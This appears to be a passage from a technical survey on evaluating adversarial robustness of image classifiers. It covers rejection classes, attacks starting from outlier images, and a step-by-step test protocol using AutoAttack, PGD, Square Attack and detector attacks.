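Early work often treated rejected attacks as successes. Abbasi and Gagné (2018), in *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, gave a CIFAR-10 classifier an extra "dustbin" class and trained it on unrelated CIFAR-100 images. They then tested it on single-step adversarial examples made for a different network:

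| Network | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | – | 47.6% |
| With dustbin class | 45.0% | 30.5% | 24.5% |

The error rate fell by almost half, which the paper described as greater robustness, but the share of correct answers also fell, by 7.4 points. With a targeted version of the attack, the share of correct answers fell from 64.6% to 49.1%. The paper's attacks on the network itself took only two steps and excluded the dustbin class as a target, so they did not test whether an attacker could force rejections.

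An attack can still be a useful test even if a detector can catch it, because an attacker who knew about the detector could adapt. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors caught nearly all AutoAttack images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and called the test unrealistically strong, but AutoAttack does not try to evade detectors.

### Attacks that start from outliers

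Robust accuracy also misses attacks that make an outlier look like a member of a class. *Better the Devil you Know* tested a CIFAR-10 network that had undergone adversarial training without outliers. The attacks tried to produce a chosen class within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

| Starting images | Success, random target | Success, least likely target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% |
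| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 photographs | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 0.0% |

When the target class was chosen at random, attacks succeeded about twice as often from photographs outside the CIFAR-10 classes as from CIFAR-10 images, and almost four times as often from noise. Adversarial training therefore protected outliers much less than ordinary inputs. One likely reason is that it trains the network to keep predicting the correct class when an ordinary image is perturbed, whereas an outlier has no correct class. The difference depends on the target, however. When the target was the least likely class, attacks succeeded no more often from ImageNet pictures than from CIFAR-10 images.

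Training on attacked outliers, with an extra class and 5,000 ImageNet pictures, cut the success rate of attacks that started with ImageNet images from 44.9% to 7.4%. This security gain would not appear in ordinary robust accuracy.

### A test protocol

1. Use the same threat model for every network. Fix the norm, the radius, the pixel range and what the attacker knows. If a network rescales its inputs, apply the perturbation before that step so that the radius means the same thing. A good result covers only this threat model. Auto-ART describes a benchmark of 16 models in which worst-case accuracy across several kinds of attack was below random guessing.

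2. Attack the full test set and save the result for each image. If that is too slow, choose one random subset in advance and use it for every network.

3. Use several attack losses. Run AutoAttack, then PGD with cross-entropy on rescaled logits and with the CW loss. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Count an image as robust only if it survives everything, and also list the score for each attack run alone on all the images.

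4. Run a black-box attack. Square Attack should also run alone, since AutoAttack gives it only the survivors. Perturbations made for the baseline should be tried on the network trained with outliers, and the reverse. If either method breaks many images that the gradient-based attacks missed, look for masking before reporting a gain.

5. Repeat the test at several radii. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, uses 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Add an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale as a check on the attack. At that radius, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. A higher figure means that the attack is failing.

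6. Attack the detector if the system has one. Set each network's threshold to accept the same share of clean validation images, such as 95%. For a detector based on the top class probability, perturb ordinary images to lower that probability and outliers to raise it. Report $R_{\text{accept}}$ together with the share of outliers that an attack can get accepted. For AUROC, also attack both groups at once, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe as strictly harder because it effectively doubles the perturbation budget.
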